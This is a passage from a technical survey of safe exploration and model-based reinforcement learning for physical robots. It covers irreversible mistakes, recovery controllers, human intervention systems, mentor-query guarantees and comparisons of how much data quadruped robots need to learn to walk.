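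The definition requires a single return policy, *π*_r, evaluated across all the models to which the robot still gives some probability. This is because a way home can exist in every one of those models without any single policy working in all of them. Suppose the robot thinks the way back is equally likely to run through an upper passage or a lower one. It knows that a way back exists, but any return policy it can choose in advance works in only half the cases.

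A further shortcut, averaging the robot's beliefs into one model and checking safety there, can make an unsafe plan look safe. Suppose a door on the way home either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model the door opens on half of all attempts, so ten attempts get the robot through with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. But the tenth attempt will go exactly like the first, so the real probability of getting home is 50%. When Moldovan and Abbeel used the averaged model on their Mars terrain, with the safety level set at 0.98, the rover did as badly as with no safety constraint. A learned world model that merges its uncertainty into a single prediction has the same problem, because the safety check needs the separate possibilities.

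### Heaven or Hell

The *δ*-safe definition takes the robot's belief as given, but being careful doesn't help a learner that has no useful belief to start from. A puzzle called "Heaven or Hell" shows why. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a choice between two actions. One leads to a state with high reward and the other to a state with low reward, and the learner can never leave either state. It cannot tell beforehand which action leads to which state.

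*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains an older version with rewards of 1 and 0, which makes the proof short. Let the run last *m* steps, and let the learner choose action 1 with probability *p*. Its expected reward is *pm* in a world where action 1 leads to Heaven, and (1 − *p*)*m* in a world where action 1 leads to Hell. The smaller of these is at most *m*/2, whereas a learner that knew which world it was in would collect *m* in either. So every learner loses, on average, at least half the available reward in at least one of the two worlds. A longer run does not help, because the loss grows in proportion to *m*. Avoiding unfamiliar actions does not help either, since the avoided action may be the good one.

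Some theoretical guarantees don't count this loss because they measure regret against the best policy from wherever the learner happens to be. In Hell all actions are equally bad, so a learner stuck there has no further regret and counts as a success. Plaut and colleagues use a stricter measure, which starts the learner and a mentor from the same state and compares their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret after *T* steps is *T* − 1, or 999 after 1,000 steps.

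*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* argues that one should not blame somebody too much for a single wrong decision made with too little information. This lenient measure seems a fair way to judge the learner, but it is less useful to the owner of a robot that has fallen down a staircase.

Plaut and colleagues sort existing guarantees by the assumption each makes to deal with irreversible errors. Most assume that every error is recoverable. Others give the learner prior knowledge, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy already known to be safe. A few let the learner ask for help, and Plaut and colleagues take this last approach.

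The puzzle is deliberately extreme. Real tables have visible edges, and a robot that has seen one object fall has some reason to expect that another will. But that expectation is prior knowledge, which the robot needs before the first push it cannot undo.

### Curiosity without end

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a harsher result about agents that never stop checking whether something better is available. The result concerns asymptotic optimality, an idea from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best possible over time, and weakly so if the shortfall disappears only on average. The best possible again means the best that can happen from the agent's present position. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*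 (2015) had already pointed out that an agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal by walking into a trap where the optimal policy is simple.

The theorem assumes that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy. It also assumes that, in the true environment, no course of action brings the agent's expected future reward ever closer to the maximum. Cohen and colleagues call this second assumption the No Heaven Assumption.

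It follows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event stays accessible to a strongly optimal agent if some recognisable situation keeps recurring where following a fixed, computable course of action for *k* steps would cause the event with probability at least *ε*, for some *ε* > 0. For a weakly optimal agent, the situation must recur with a positive long-run frequency. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", which is Cohen and colleagues' term for being unable to destroy itself.

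The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries some course of action *n* times and never tries it again. Some computable environment has matched the true one exactly so far but would give the maximum reward forever after attempt *n* + 1. The agent falls short of the optimum in that environment, which contradicts the premise. So it must try every course of action infinitely often, including those that might destroy it. If each attempt has a probability of at least *ε* of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving *n* separate attempts is at most (1 − *ε*)^*n*, which goes to zero as *n* grows.

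One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. The researcher thought it unlikely that he would fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

No real robot meets the first premise. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that an agent with this property across all computable environments cannot itself be computable, so an ordinary program on a robot can only approximate it. Engineers do not usually aim for it anyway. They train a robot on a few tasks, stop when it works well enough and freeze the policy. The theorem also concerns an infinite future and gives no time by which the accident will happen.

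Cohen and colleagues apply "incapacitated" to an advanced agent in the open world, which would lose many other abilities if it lost the ability to destroy itself. A robot arm bolted to a bench behind a guard rail, with a motor too weak to damage its own gears, cannot destroy itself to begin with, and that limit is not a problem.

A warning about exploration rules that never permanently give up on an action does carry over. A Bayesian agent can give up, because it weighs the chance of a discovery against the reward lost by looking for it. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, while a second action gives nothing at first and may or may not start giving 1 at some unknown time. At the outset, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the action fails at step 100, the probability that it will never give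 a reward is 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. The agent then does better to stop, even though it may be wrong. It can reach that conclusion only because it started with a probability for each possibility.

### A small risk, many times over

Nobody needs an infinite future to see the problem. If each trial destroys the robot with probability *p*, independently of the others, it survives *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*:

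| Risk per trial | 100 trials | 1,000 trials | 5,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.001% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A risk of one in a thousand per trial leaves almost no chance of getting through 5,000 trials. The same arithmetic applies to *δ*. A robot that makes 50 outings, each with an independent 98% chance of return, has a 0.36 probability of completing them all. In practice the risks may not be independent, since a robot that has returned once by a particular route has learned that the route is open.

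For a robot to have a 95% chance of surviving 5,000 trials, the risk of an accident on each trial must be no more than about one in 100,000. Trial and error is an impractical way to confirm this, because ruling out a higher risk with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 trials without an accident. At the pace of the cable-routing session described earlier, 200 attempts in 5.2 hours, that would take 7,800 hours, or nearly eleven months around the clock. A clean record of 1,000 trials is weak evidence, because a robot with a one-in-a-thousand risk per trial would achieve it more than a third of the time.

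The risk should fall as the robot learns, but this helps less than one might hope. If the risk starts at 0.1% per trial and halves every 1,000 trials, the robot's probability of surviving indefinitely is 0.24. Most of the danger comes early, when the robot knows least. The robot also cannot learn from an accident that destroys it, even though that accident would have taught it the most.

Other robots can learn from that accident, however. If a company spreads the 5,000 trials over a fleet, with a 0.1% risk of losing a robot in each trial, it loses five robots on average, and the rest can train on the recordings. The company can tolerate that expense if the robots are cheap 3D-printed arms. But having a fleet doesn't undo an injury to a patient in surgery, and it isn't an option when there is only one rover on a planet.

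### Where the warning comes from

When a mistake is permanent, the robot needs knowledge of the danger that it cannot safely get by trial and error. This need alone does not justify a world model, because there are other ways to meet it. An engineer can lower the motor's top speed or put a rim around the table. A person can take over with a controller, as in HIL-SERL, and recordings of another robot's accidents may also work.

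Li and colleagues used a world model to predict a robot's failures during practice. A person first deliberately steered a physical robot arm into the kinds of failure it was likely to meet, which took ten to twenty minutes per task. The world model was trained on recordings of these failures and of successes, then used to predict, a few steps ahead, when the current policy was likely to fail. In one task the robot had to push an object around a wall. The object was only assumed to be fragile, and touching the wall counted as breaking it. The robot could learn about breakage without breaking anything because people had decided beforehand what would count as damage and had shown it examples.

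In this arrangement the person supplies the warning, and the model applies it to positions slightly different from those in the recordings. A fixed rule would be simpler where the danger stays in one place, such as the edge of a table. But the danger from a plank that gives way one time in five depends on what the robot does next, so a list of forbidden places cannot describe it. The robot then needs to predict where a sequence of actions will lead before carrying it out.

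## Methods for exploring safely

Methods for exploring safely differ mainly in how the robot can tell that an action might lead to a state it cannot leave. It may rely on a map, practice at getting back, a working recovery controller, a person or a learned model.

### Planning the way home first

The rover that Moldovan and Abbeel simulated on Mars relied on a map and a planning algorithm. Because the exact *δ*-safety problem is NP-hard, the algorithm plans in a single averaged model and subtracts a penalty wherever the rover is unsure of the physics:

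*σ*(*s*, *a*) = Σ_{s′} E_β[min(0, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) − *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*))]

Here *p* is the average of the unknown transition probability *P* under the belief *β*. The penalty is zero if the rover is certain of what an action will do, and negative otherwise. The two researchers prove that the penalised model never overstates the chance of getting home, so any policy that passes the test in this model is *δ*-safe.

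The penalty corrects the mistake about the door that either always opens or never does. If the door opens with probability *q*, where *q* is at least 1/2, each attempt incurs a penalty of 2*q*(1 − *q*). This reduces the calculated chance of getting through to 2*q* − 1, even with unlimited attempts. For example, an 80% chance becomes 60%, and a 50% chance becomes zero. In this case the method overestimates the probability of failure by a factor of two, so it will reject some journeys that are safe enough.

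Planning then takes two steps. Ignoring exploration, the planner first finds, for every state, the return policy with the best penalised chance of reaching home. It then finds the outbound policy that will uncover the most new information while keeping the penalised chance of getting home at or above *δ*. Fixing the return policy first doesn't make the plan worse, because that policy has no effect on how much the rover discovers on the way out. Both steps can be solved with standard linear programming. The rover makes one move, updates its belief with what it sees and plans again.

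The method would achieve little if the rover could learn about a place only by going there. Many learning algorithms treat the uncertainty about each transition as independent, which keeps the calculations simple. A rover that assumed this could find out whether it can climb out of a crater only by driving in and trying. Moldovan and Abbeel instead model uncertainty about the height of the ground. The height of one square affects the slopes to and from all its neighbours, so the rover can learn about many moves it has never made from one measurement taken at a distance.

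The simulated terrain measured two kilometres by one, divided into squares of 20 metres. The rover began with a height map made from orbit and refined it with its own measurements, whose error grew from about a millimetre at its wheels to ten centimetres at a distance of 100 metres. With a looser requirement than 98%, it learned more still:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain | Planning time per move |
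|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

These figures come from one stretch of terrain, but the safety constraint also increased the share of the map that the robot uncovered in many randomly generated grid worlds. A required chance of 1.0 was impossible on Mars because the rover's height estimates were always somewhat uncertain.

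The rover's designers in effect gave it most of its world model before it moved. They specified which slopes it could climb, and it had to learn only where they were, by looking. The guarantee would have failed if the wheels had slipped on gentler slopes than the designers assumed.

### Learning the way back

A robot without a map can try to learn how to return by practice. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and then the reset policy tries to restore the starting state.

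The reset policy has its own critic, *Q*_reset(*s*, *a*). If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, this critic estimates the probability that the robot can still reset after taking action *a* in state *s*. The system checks this estimate before every action of the forward policy. If it is below a threshold, the system cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy. As the reset policy improves, the robot can explore further. If several resets in a row fail, the system treats the state as irreversible and requests a manual reset.

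All the experiments took place in simulation. A robot pushing a puck reached the same reward as with ordinary training but needed half as many manual resets. A robot learning to run along a cliff top needed about a tenth as many resets and ended with a higher reward, because it spent less time at the bottom of the cliff. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

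However, the reset critic has to learn from experience. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. Their method therefore reduces the number of falls but does not prevent the first one. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether somebody has to retrieve a block or replace a wine glass.

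PAINT, introduced by Xie and colleagues in 2022, relies more directly on help from people. It trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states and requests a reset when the predicted probability that the current state is reversible drops below 0.5. At each reset, a person also labels which of the recent states were irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too, so the person only has to find the first. The person labels the middle state of the recording, then the middle state of whichever half contains the change, and so on, which takes about 17 labels for a run of 100,000 steps.

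PAINT also lowers the estimated value of any action that leads into a state labelled irreversible, which teaches the policy to avoid those states. Over three million simulated steps, it needed 80 resets on a mug-moving task and 124 on a peg-insertion task, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. People would have had to answer about 1,000 questions for the mug task and 2,100 for the peg task. In a maze with trenches, PAINT needed 3,260 labels, compared with the 200,000 that two older safety methods required.

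Here again the robot learns about irreversible states by entering them. In the maze, Xie and colleagues found that learning was more efficient if the agent moved at random after it predicted that it was stuck, since this produced more varied examples of these states. Moving at random would be harmless for a physical robot that has just knocked a peg off a table, but not for one lying on its back with its motors running.

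A recovery controller that works from the start prevents much of this early damage. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) gave simulated walking robots such a controller and defined a safe region around the upright posture. Whenever a robot leaves the region, the controller takes over and returns it to standing.

The handover creates a problem for learning, because an ordinary update gives the policy credit or blame for actions that the recovery controller took. A common remedy reweights each action by how likely the two controllers were to choose it, but this fails if the recovery controller always picks the same action, since it then has no probability density to divide by. SafeExplorer leaves those steps out of the gradient instead:

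∇*J* = E[(Σ_t **1**[*s*_t is in the safe region] ∇log *π*(*a*_t | *s*_t)) · *r*(*τ*)]

The indicator **1** equals 1 inside the safe region and 0 outside it. The update therefore changes only the probabilities of actions that the policy itself chose, although the return *r*(*τ*) still covers the whole run, including recoveries.

With a recovery controller, the three simulated robots fell 255, 43 and 21 times less often during training than with the same learning algorithm alone. The robot with the 43-fold reduction had a poor recovery controller, and 8.7% of its recoveries ended in a fall. These ratios don't count falls from training the recovery controller itself, which would occur if it were trained by trial and error on a real machine. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) also needs prior knowledge, since its ground robot starts in a region already known to be safe and explores outwards from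 there.

### Automating the person with the controller

On real robot arms, the usual safeguard is still a person who watches and takes over, as in HIL-SERL. Two systems from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore automate much of this supervision.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, argue that most takeovers have little to do with danger, and that people step in mainly because the robot is getting nowhere. Their system estimates progress towards finishing the task as a value *V* between 0 and 1 and calculates

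*R*_t = (1 − *V*_t) Σ_i *γ*_r^*i* (*ε* − Δ*V*_{t−i})

over the last eight steps. Δ*V* is the gain in value at each step, *ε* is the gain expected of a healthy attempt, and *γ*_r makes older steps count for less. *R* rises when progress stalls for several steps in a row, but a brief dip has little effect. This is useful because robots often seem to lose ground for a moment while regrasping an object. When the score is high enough, the system searches its memory for a similar situation from which an earlier attempt got back on track, and steers the arm towards the state that attempt reached.

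The system includes a small world model that predicts an abstract summary of the next camera image and uses it to estimate an action's value. In a test on two tasks, removing the prediction lowered the success rate from 95% to 90% and raised the share of steps under human control from 11.1% to 15.8%. Each task had 20 evaluation attempts, so the difference in success is two of the 40 attempts.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) followed in October with a system that learns during training whether to give control to the policy still being trained, a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path, or CodePolicy, a plan built from ready-made movements for the task and the estimated positions of objects. Using either of the last two carries a small penalty. The system also makes the learning policy act alone from time to time, because constant help would hide how much it has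 improved.

Both studies used a real arm and five tasks, though not the same five:

| Study and method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| June: HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| June: failure prediction | 77% | 24.6% |
| June: UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| October: HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| October: AutoSERL, guided by one demonstration | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| October: UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
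| October: UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The drop in human control is more convincing than the gain in success. In the June study, UniIntervene had seven more successes in 100 attempts than HIL-SERL, which could easily be chance. But the intervention rates also depend on the operator and the set-up. When the task was wiping a whiteboard, which both studies tested, people controlled HIL-SERL for 30.5% of the steps in June and 63.1% in October, but controlled UniIntervene for 10.9% both times.

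The 0.8% figure also needs context, because a person or an automatic helper controlled the robot for 56% of the training steps, and it was nearly always a helper. When Lin and colleagues removed CodePolicy, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Much of the human work has therefore moved from steering the robot to preparing a plan for each task. On one task, the help was largely temporary, as the learning policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% while its own success rate rose from zero to 88%.

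Both systems keep a human override for unsafe situations, so somebody has to watch the robot. The systems reduce the attention required only if that person can look away, which neither study tested. Deng and colleagues conclude that slow, unproductive exploration is a bigger problem than catastrophic failure in this kind of training. This suggests that avoiding permanent mistakes is a minor reason to learn a model first for tabletop tasks, but it is little evidence about robots that can fall downstairs.

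### Trusting a new model gradually

*MoDem-V2* (Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) shows the risk of letting a physical arm act on a new world model. The original MoDem starts from a few demonstrations, learns a world model and plans with it. It had worked well in simulation, but on the real arm it pressed too hard against a ramp and tripped a safety fault within the first two episodes of exploration.

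The planner searched the arm's full range of actions, but the model was trained only on data close to the demonstrations. Its predictions elsewhere were little better than guesses, and the planner would choose whichever action had the best predicted outcome. The arm already had hard limits on speed and torque, but these did not prevent the faults, and tighter limits might have left it too weak for the task. Penalising high torque did not help in simulation either, because the penalty applies only after the robot has pushed too hard.

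MoDem-V2 makes three changes. First, it draws candidate actions from a learned policy instead of from the whole range, which keeps them near situations that the model has seen. Second, it hands over control gradually. At the start, a policy that imitates the demonstrations chooses every action. The probability that the planner chooses instead then rises steadily from 0 to 1 as real data come in. Third, it trains several critics and scores each plan by

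*w*₁ · mean(*φ*) + *w*₂ · std(*φ*)

where *φ* stands for the critics' separate estimates and *w*₂ is negative. A plan on which the critics disagree gets a lower score than one with the same average on which they agree. Disagreement is a rough sign that the robot has little experience of what the plan would lead to.

With ten demonstrations per task, the arm learned to push an object across a table, push one up a ramp, lift a juice container out of a bin and turn a water bottle upright in its fingers. Each task took at most about two hours of real data, or 90,000 steps at 12.5 steps per second. On all four, the best policy clearly outperformed the imitation policy it started from. The bottle task remained difficult, with a 40% success rate after slightly over an hour of practice. In simulation, Lancaster and colleagues counted a violation whenever the arm exceeded its torque limits or pressed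 with more than 100 newtons. MoDem-V2 generally had far fewer violations than MoDem and learned about as quickly.

This partly answers the worry that, under the weak version of the argument, a robot first acts when its model is at its worst. An imitation policy can take those first actions without relying on the model. But the imitation policy needs demonstrations, and the method also assumes that every attempt can start from nearly the same position. On the ramp, this was possible because the block slid back down.

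### Asking a mentor

None of these experiments comes with a guarantee for a learner that begins with no knowledge. Plaut and colleagues prove one for a learner that can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current state. One question is enough in Heaven or Hell, but in an environment where no state ever occurs twice, the learner would have to keep asking forever unless it could apply answers from one state to another.

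Their key assumption, local generalisation, is that they do. Let *μ*(*s*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* in state *s* avoids catastrophe, and let *π*^m(*s*) be the mentor's action there. For some constant *L*,

|*μ*(*s*, *π*^m(*s*)) − *μ*(*s*, *π*^m(*s′*))| ≤ *L* · ‖*s* − *s′*‖

The left side is the change in safety when the learner, in state *s*, copies what the mentor did in a different state *s′*. This change must be small if the two states are close.

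The learner runs an ordinary learning algorithm that proposes an action at each step. If the mentor has already shown that action in a state within a distance *ε* of the current one, the learner takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and remembers it. It also occasionally asks at random, so that the underlying algorithm keeps learning.

Whenever the learner acts without asking and chooses wrongly, the added risk is at most *Lε*. The total added risk is therefore at most *Lε* times the number of wrong choices. Plaut and colleagues make *ε* smaller for longer runs, and they show that the number of wrong choices grows slowly enough for the total to shrink towards zero. They then prove that a learner which avoids catastrophe this reliably in general must also collect nearly as much reward as the mentor. For a run of *T* steps with states described by *n* numbers, both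 the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

*T*^{(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)}

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent is less than 1, so the learner asks less and less often and its average reward approaches the mentor's. This holds even though some errors are permanent and nobody ever resets the learner.

But the exponent is only just below 1 when *n* is large. The questions have to cover the whole state space at a spacing of about *ε*, and the number of points this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ignoring the constants, the bound works out as follows:

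| Dimensions of the state | Share of the first million steps spent asking | Steps until the share falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 20 | 72% | 10⁴² |

The arm that bounces a ball on a paddle has 20 dimensions of state. Even with half that many, the robot would need 10²² steps, which would take about 30 trillion years at ten steps a second. These are worst-case limits, and a real learner might need far fewer questions, especially if it began with recordings, which the theorem does not account for. But as it stands, the guarantee is of little practical use for a robot with cameras.

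The assumption about similar states is also demanding. Suppose a mentor pushes a cup ten centimetres when it stands eleven centimetres from the edge of a table. The same push would break the cup if it stood nine centimetres from the edge. The two positions have almost the same coordinates, so *L* would have to be very large, which would weaken the guarantee. For a similar case in medicine, Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the state would place the two situations far apart. That is true, but whoever supplies such a description has already told the learner where the danger lies. The learner also needs to measure these distances perfectly and observe the full state. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

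The mentor must also be available whenever the learner meets something new. A robot arm can stop and wait for an answer, but a running robot that asks for help will probably fall over before the answer comes. And the theorem guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor.

### When a model is worth having

The agent learning from a mentor never predicts what will happen next, and SafeExplorer only has to detect that a robot has left the safe region. If a competent teacher or a well-tested recovery controller is available, using it may well take less work than learning a good model. In that case, the danger of permanent mistakes is no reason to delay acting until the robot has such a model.

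A model is hard to replace when no one has demonstrated a similar task and no controller could recover from a mistake. A Mars rover, for example, has to judge whether it could climb out of a crater before it drives in. Similarly, once a falling cup has left the table, it is too late for a recovery controller to react.

Having a model did not by itself make MoDem safe. MoDem-V2 and the rover did better because they accounted for their models' uncertainty. MoDem-V2 lowered the scores of plans on which its critics disagreed, and the rover subtracted a penalty for uncertain ground. A robot that relies on its model to avoid permanent mistakes therefore needs accurate estimates of the model's uncertainty. Checking those estimates is harder than checking whether the model's predictions are right on average.

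## How a learned model reduces the real samples needed

A world model that doesn't protect against accidents may still be worth learning if it saves enough real-world samples. The case for learning a model first assumes that a robot needs fewer samples to learn to predict than to learn a policy by trial and error. There is good reason to expect this, and early experiments on physical robots seemed to support it. Since 2022, however, a robot has learned to walk without a model, using no more data than robots that learned one.

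### What one recorded step can teach

In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. Its state is described by 45 numbers, which cover the body's speed and rotation, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of every joint. The model predicts all 45 for each fiftieth of a second, and each recorded step can be used to correct all 45 predictions, while a trial-and-error learner gets a single reward from the same step. The model can learn from a step whatever the reward, though the step doesn't hold 45 times as much information, because the numbers overlap. For example, a joint's speed largely determines its next angle.

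A model also lets the policy learn more from each state the robot has visited. A recording shows only what happened after the action the robot took. Suppose a robot has recorded 1,000 steps. From each of those states, a model can try ten different actions and follow each one for 20 steps, which makes 200,000 imagined steps. Training the policy on these steps takes only computation and makes further use of what the model has already learned. The steps add no new information about the physics, because they all come from the model, so if the model is wrong about the untried actions, the policy learns its errors too.

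Computers can produce far more imagined steps than a laboratory could collect on real robots. For each policy update, Li and colleagues run 4,096 imagined copies of ANYmal D for 100 steps each. One physical robot would need 2.3 hours to take the same 409,600 steps.

### Collect, fit, imagine, repeat

Most methods that train a policy inside a learned model follow the same loop:

1. Run the current policy on the robot for a while and store every step.
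2. Fit the model to the stored steps.
3. Pick stored states as starting points and run the policy from each of them inside the model, for *H* steps.
4. Improve the policy on these imagined rollouts.
5. Return to step 1 with the improved policy.

The robot must keep returning to step 1 because a better policy reaches new states. A robot that can only shuffle collects no data about running, so a model fitted to its data cannot be trusted to predict running. New data fill that gap and expose any behaviour that succeeds in the model but fails on the robot.

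Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture (1990) runs this loop once per real step. The agent updates both its value estimates and its model from that step, then makes several more updates from imagined steps.

PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen published in 2011, takes longer turns and uses a Gaussian process as its model, a statistical method that gives every prediction a margin of error, which widens where data are scarce. PILCO became a standard example of learning from very little data. In *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues (2018) call this line of research "micro-data" learning, which aims to teach a robot in about a dozen trials or a few minutes. But Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) point out in *Offline Robotic World Model* that PILCO scales poorly to systems with many dimensions. Gaussian processes are also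 poor at modeling feet striking the ground, because contact changes the motion abruptly.

Neural networks replaced them. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, used a method called Dreamer, which can learn from camera images. It compresses each observation into a compact code and predicts the next code instead of the next image, which is quicker and reduces the build-up of errors. The policy practises on imagined rollouts of 16 steps. Most tasks last longer than that, so a critic, *v*, estimates the reward still to come, and training moves its estimate at each imagined step towards

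*V*_t = *r*_t + *γ*[(1 − *λ*) *v*(*s*_{t+1}) + *λV*_{t+1}], with *V*_H = *v*(*s*_H)

where *r*_t is the reward that the model predicts. The setting *λ* lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the target uses one predicted reward and then relies on the critic. At 1, it uses every predicted reward up to the end of the rollout before turning to the critic.

### Planning at the moment of action

A robot can also use a model without training a policy, by replanning before every action (model-predictive control). Nagabandi and Kahn (2017) describe one version in *Model-based reinforcement learning with neural network dynamics*. The planner generates random action sequences of *H* steps and selects the one with the highest total predicted reward.

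In this scheme, *H* has to be a compromise. The robot may greedily move into a position it cannot recover from if *H* is too short, but the predictions drift away from reality if it is too long, which made a running robot do worse in simulation.

Planning makes a model easy to reuse. Nagabandi and Kahn trained one model for each of several simulated robots, using random movements, and then sent the robots along different paths just by changing the reward. A policy trained in imagination needs further training whenever the reward changes, but it chooses actions faster because it doesn't have to search. The policy for ANYmal D produces an action in about a millisecond.

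### From random twitching to walking

Nagabandi and Kahn's group also tried this kind of planning on the VelociRoACH, a six-legged robot ten centimetres long. A model trained on 17 minutes of random movement was good enough to steer the robot along set paths at high speed. Model-free methods at the time often needed millions of samples.

However, the model captured much about the floor as well as the robot, so it worked best on the surface where its data was collected. A model trained on both carpet and styrofoam did worse than one trained only on the surface being tested. In simulation, planning with a model also performed well below the best model-free learners, although those had thousands of times more experience. A robot with a model became fairly good very quickly and then stopped improving. Adding model-free training closed this gap but required more samples.

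*DayDreamer* went further because its robots learned without demonstrations or a simulator. In its best-known result, a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, started on its back. It rolled over within five minutes, learned to stand about 20 minutes later, and was walking after an hour. The researchers then pushed it with a pole, and within ten minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. A robot trained with SAC, a widely used model-free method, learned to roll over in the same time but never stood up.

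Wu and colleagues ran the same algorithm with the same settings on three other robots. Two arms learned to move objects between bins, one in eight hours and the other in ten. Both approached the speed of a person controlling the arm with a joystick. The model-free methods learned only to pick an object up and drop it back in the same bin. A small wheeled robot learned to reach a goal within two hours, but a model-free method, DrQv2, did equally well on that task.

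These comparisons suggest that a learned model saves data, but they don't establish how much. The quadruped result comes from a single training run. More importantly, a model-free method that fails within an hour may be using its data poorly, and a better one might succeed with the same amount.

### The same robot without a model

Within two months of *DayDreamer*, *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) used a better model-free method to train an A1 robot to walk in under 20,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of data. By their count, *DayDreamer* took 72,000 steps. They built on SAC, which had failed in the *DayDreamer* experiments, and reused old data much more heavily, updating the critic 20 times for every new step on the robot. So many updates can make a critic overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the data, so they added standard techniques to limit this error.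 The robot learned to walk on grass, bark mulch, a mattress and a hiking trail, each time with roughly 20,000 steps.

The *DayDreamer* robot had the harder task because it had to learn to get up after a fall, whereas Smith and colleagues gave their robot a ready-made policy for this. They also limited each joint to a narrow range around a sensible posture, and in simulation the robot made no progress without that limit. Some of the saving therefore came from knowledge that people had put in beforehand.

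Similar help can go into a model. Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data*, started from the standard equation of motion for a robot with legs:

*M*(*q*)*q̈* + *C*(*q*, *q̇*) + *G*(*q*) = *Bτ* + *J*ᵀ*F* + *τ*_d

The left side of the equation of motion covers inertia, gravity and the forces caused by the robot's own motion. The right side covers the motor torques, the forces from the ground and the damping in the joints. The manufacturer's design data determine everything except the ground forces and the damping, so the network has to learn only those two. The robot, a Unitree Go1, ran the loop 18 times, taking 1,000 real steps each time. By the end, it walked at 0.98 metres per second on hard ground and 0.53 on memory foam.

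| | Real steps | Length of data | What the robot was given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, A1 with a model | 72,000 | 1 hour | no reset policy or simulator |
| Smith and colleagues, A1 without a model | under 20,000 | 17 minutes | a reset policy and narrow joint limits |
| Levy and colleagues, Go1 with a model | 18,000 | 3 minutes | the equations of motion, a basic gait and motion-capture cameras |

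The Go1's three minutes and the A1's 17 contain almost the same number of steps, because the Go1 recorded 100 steps a second and the A1 only 20. Wear and supervision depend more on minutes, but the number of steps is closer to what the learner has to work with. Steps recorded closer together are also more alike, though.

Levy and colleagues acknowledge that models built purely from neural networks generalise poorly from scarce data and so do not outperform modern model-free methods. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues point out that a method that needs fewer trials because it started with more prior knowledge is not necessarily more efficient than one that started with less and needed more trials. On this evidence, a quadruped can learn to walk from about 20,000 steps with or without a model, provided that people build in enough prior knowledge.

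### Newer models of legged robots

*Robotic World Model* compares a policy trained using a learned model with one trained using PPO, a model-free method that learns only from fresh data. The two policies followed speed commands equally well on the physical ANYmal D, but PPO needed 250 million steps and the learned model needed 6 million. At 50 steps a second, PPO's steps would take 58 days and the model's would take 33 hours.

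But all of those steps took place in a physics simulator, where they are easy to collect. Learning with the model took 55 minutes of computing, including the time to train the model, while PPO took ten. The 6 million steps also came from policies that had already learned similar tasks, and the count appears to exclude the steps needed to train them. Li and colleagues report that data from a mediocre policy can also work. They did not attempt the full loop on a physical robot, because even in simulation the policy caused more than 20 failures on average as it exploited errors in the model.

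*Offline Robotic World Model*, by Li and colleagues, comes closer to a test with real samples. An ANYmal D robot walked around a marked area for about an hour while a computer recorded 180,000 time steps. The researchers trained a new policy entirely inside a model learned from those recordings, then ran it on the robot. The new policy needed no practice on the robot, which is valuable when the robot is heavy and falls are best avoided. The method did not save samples, however. The 180,000 steps were nine times what the A1 needed to learn from scratch, and collecting them required a policy that could already walk. Li and colleagues also report that real recordings alone were not enough for fully stable training, partly because they lacked the foot-contact labels that simulated data could supply.

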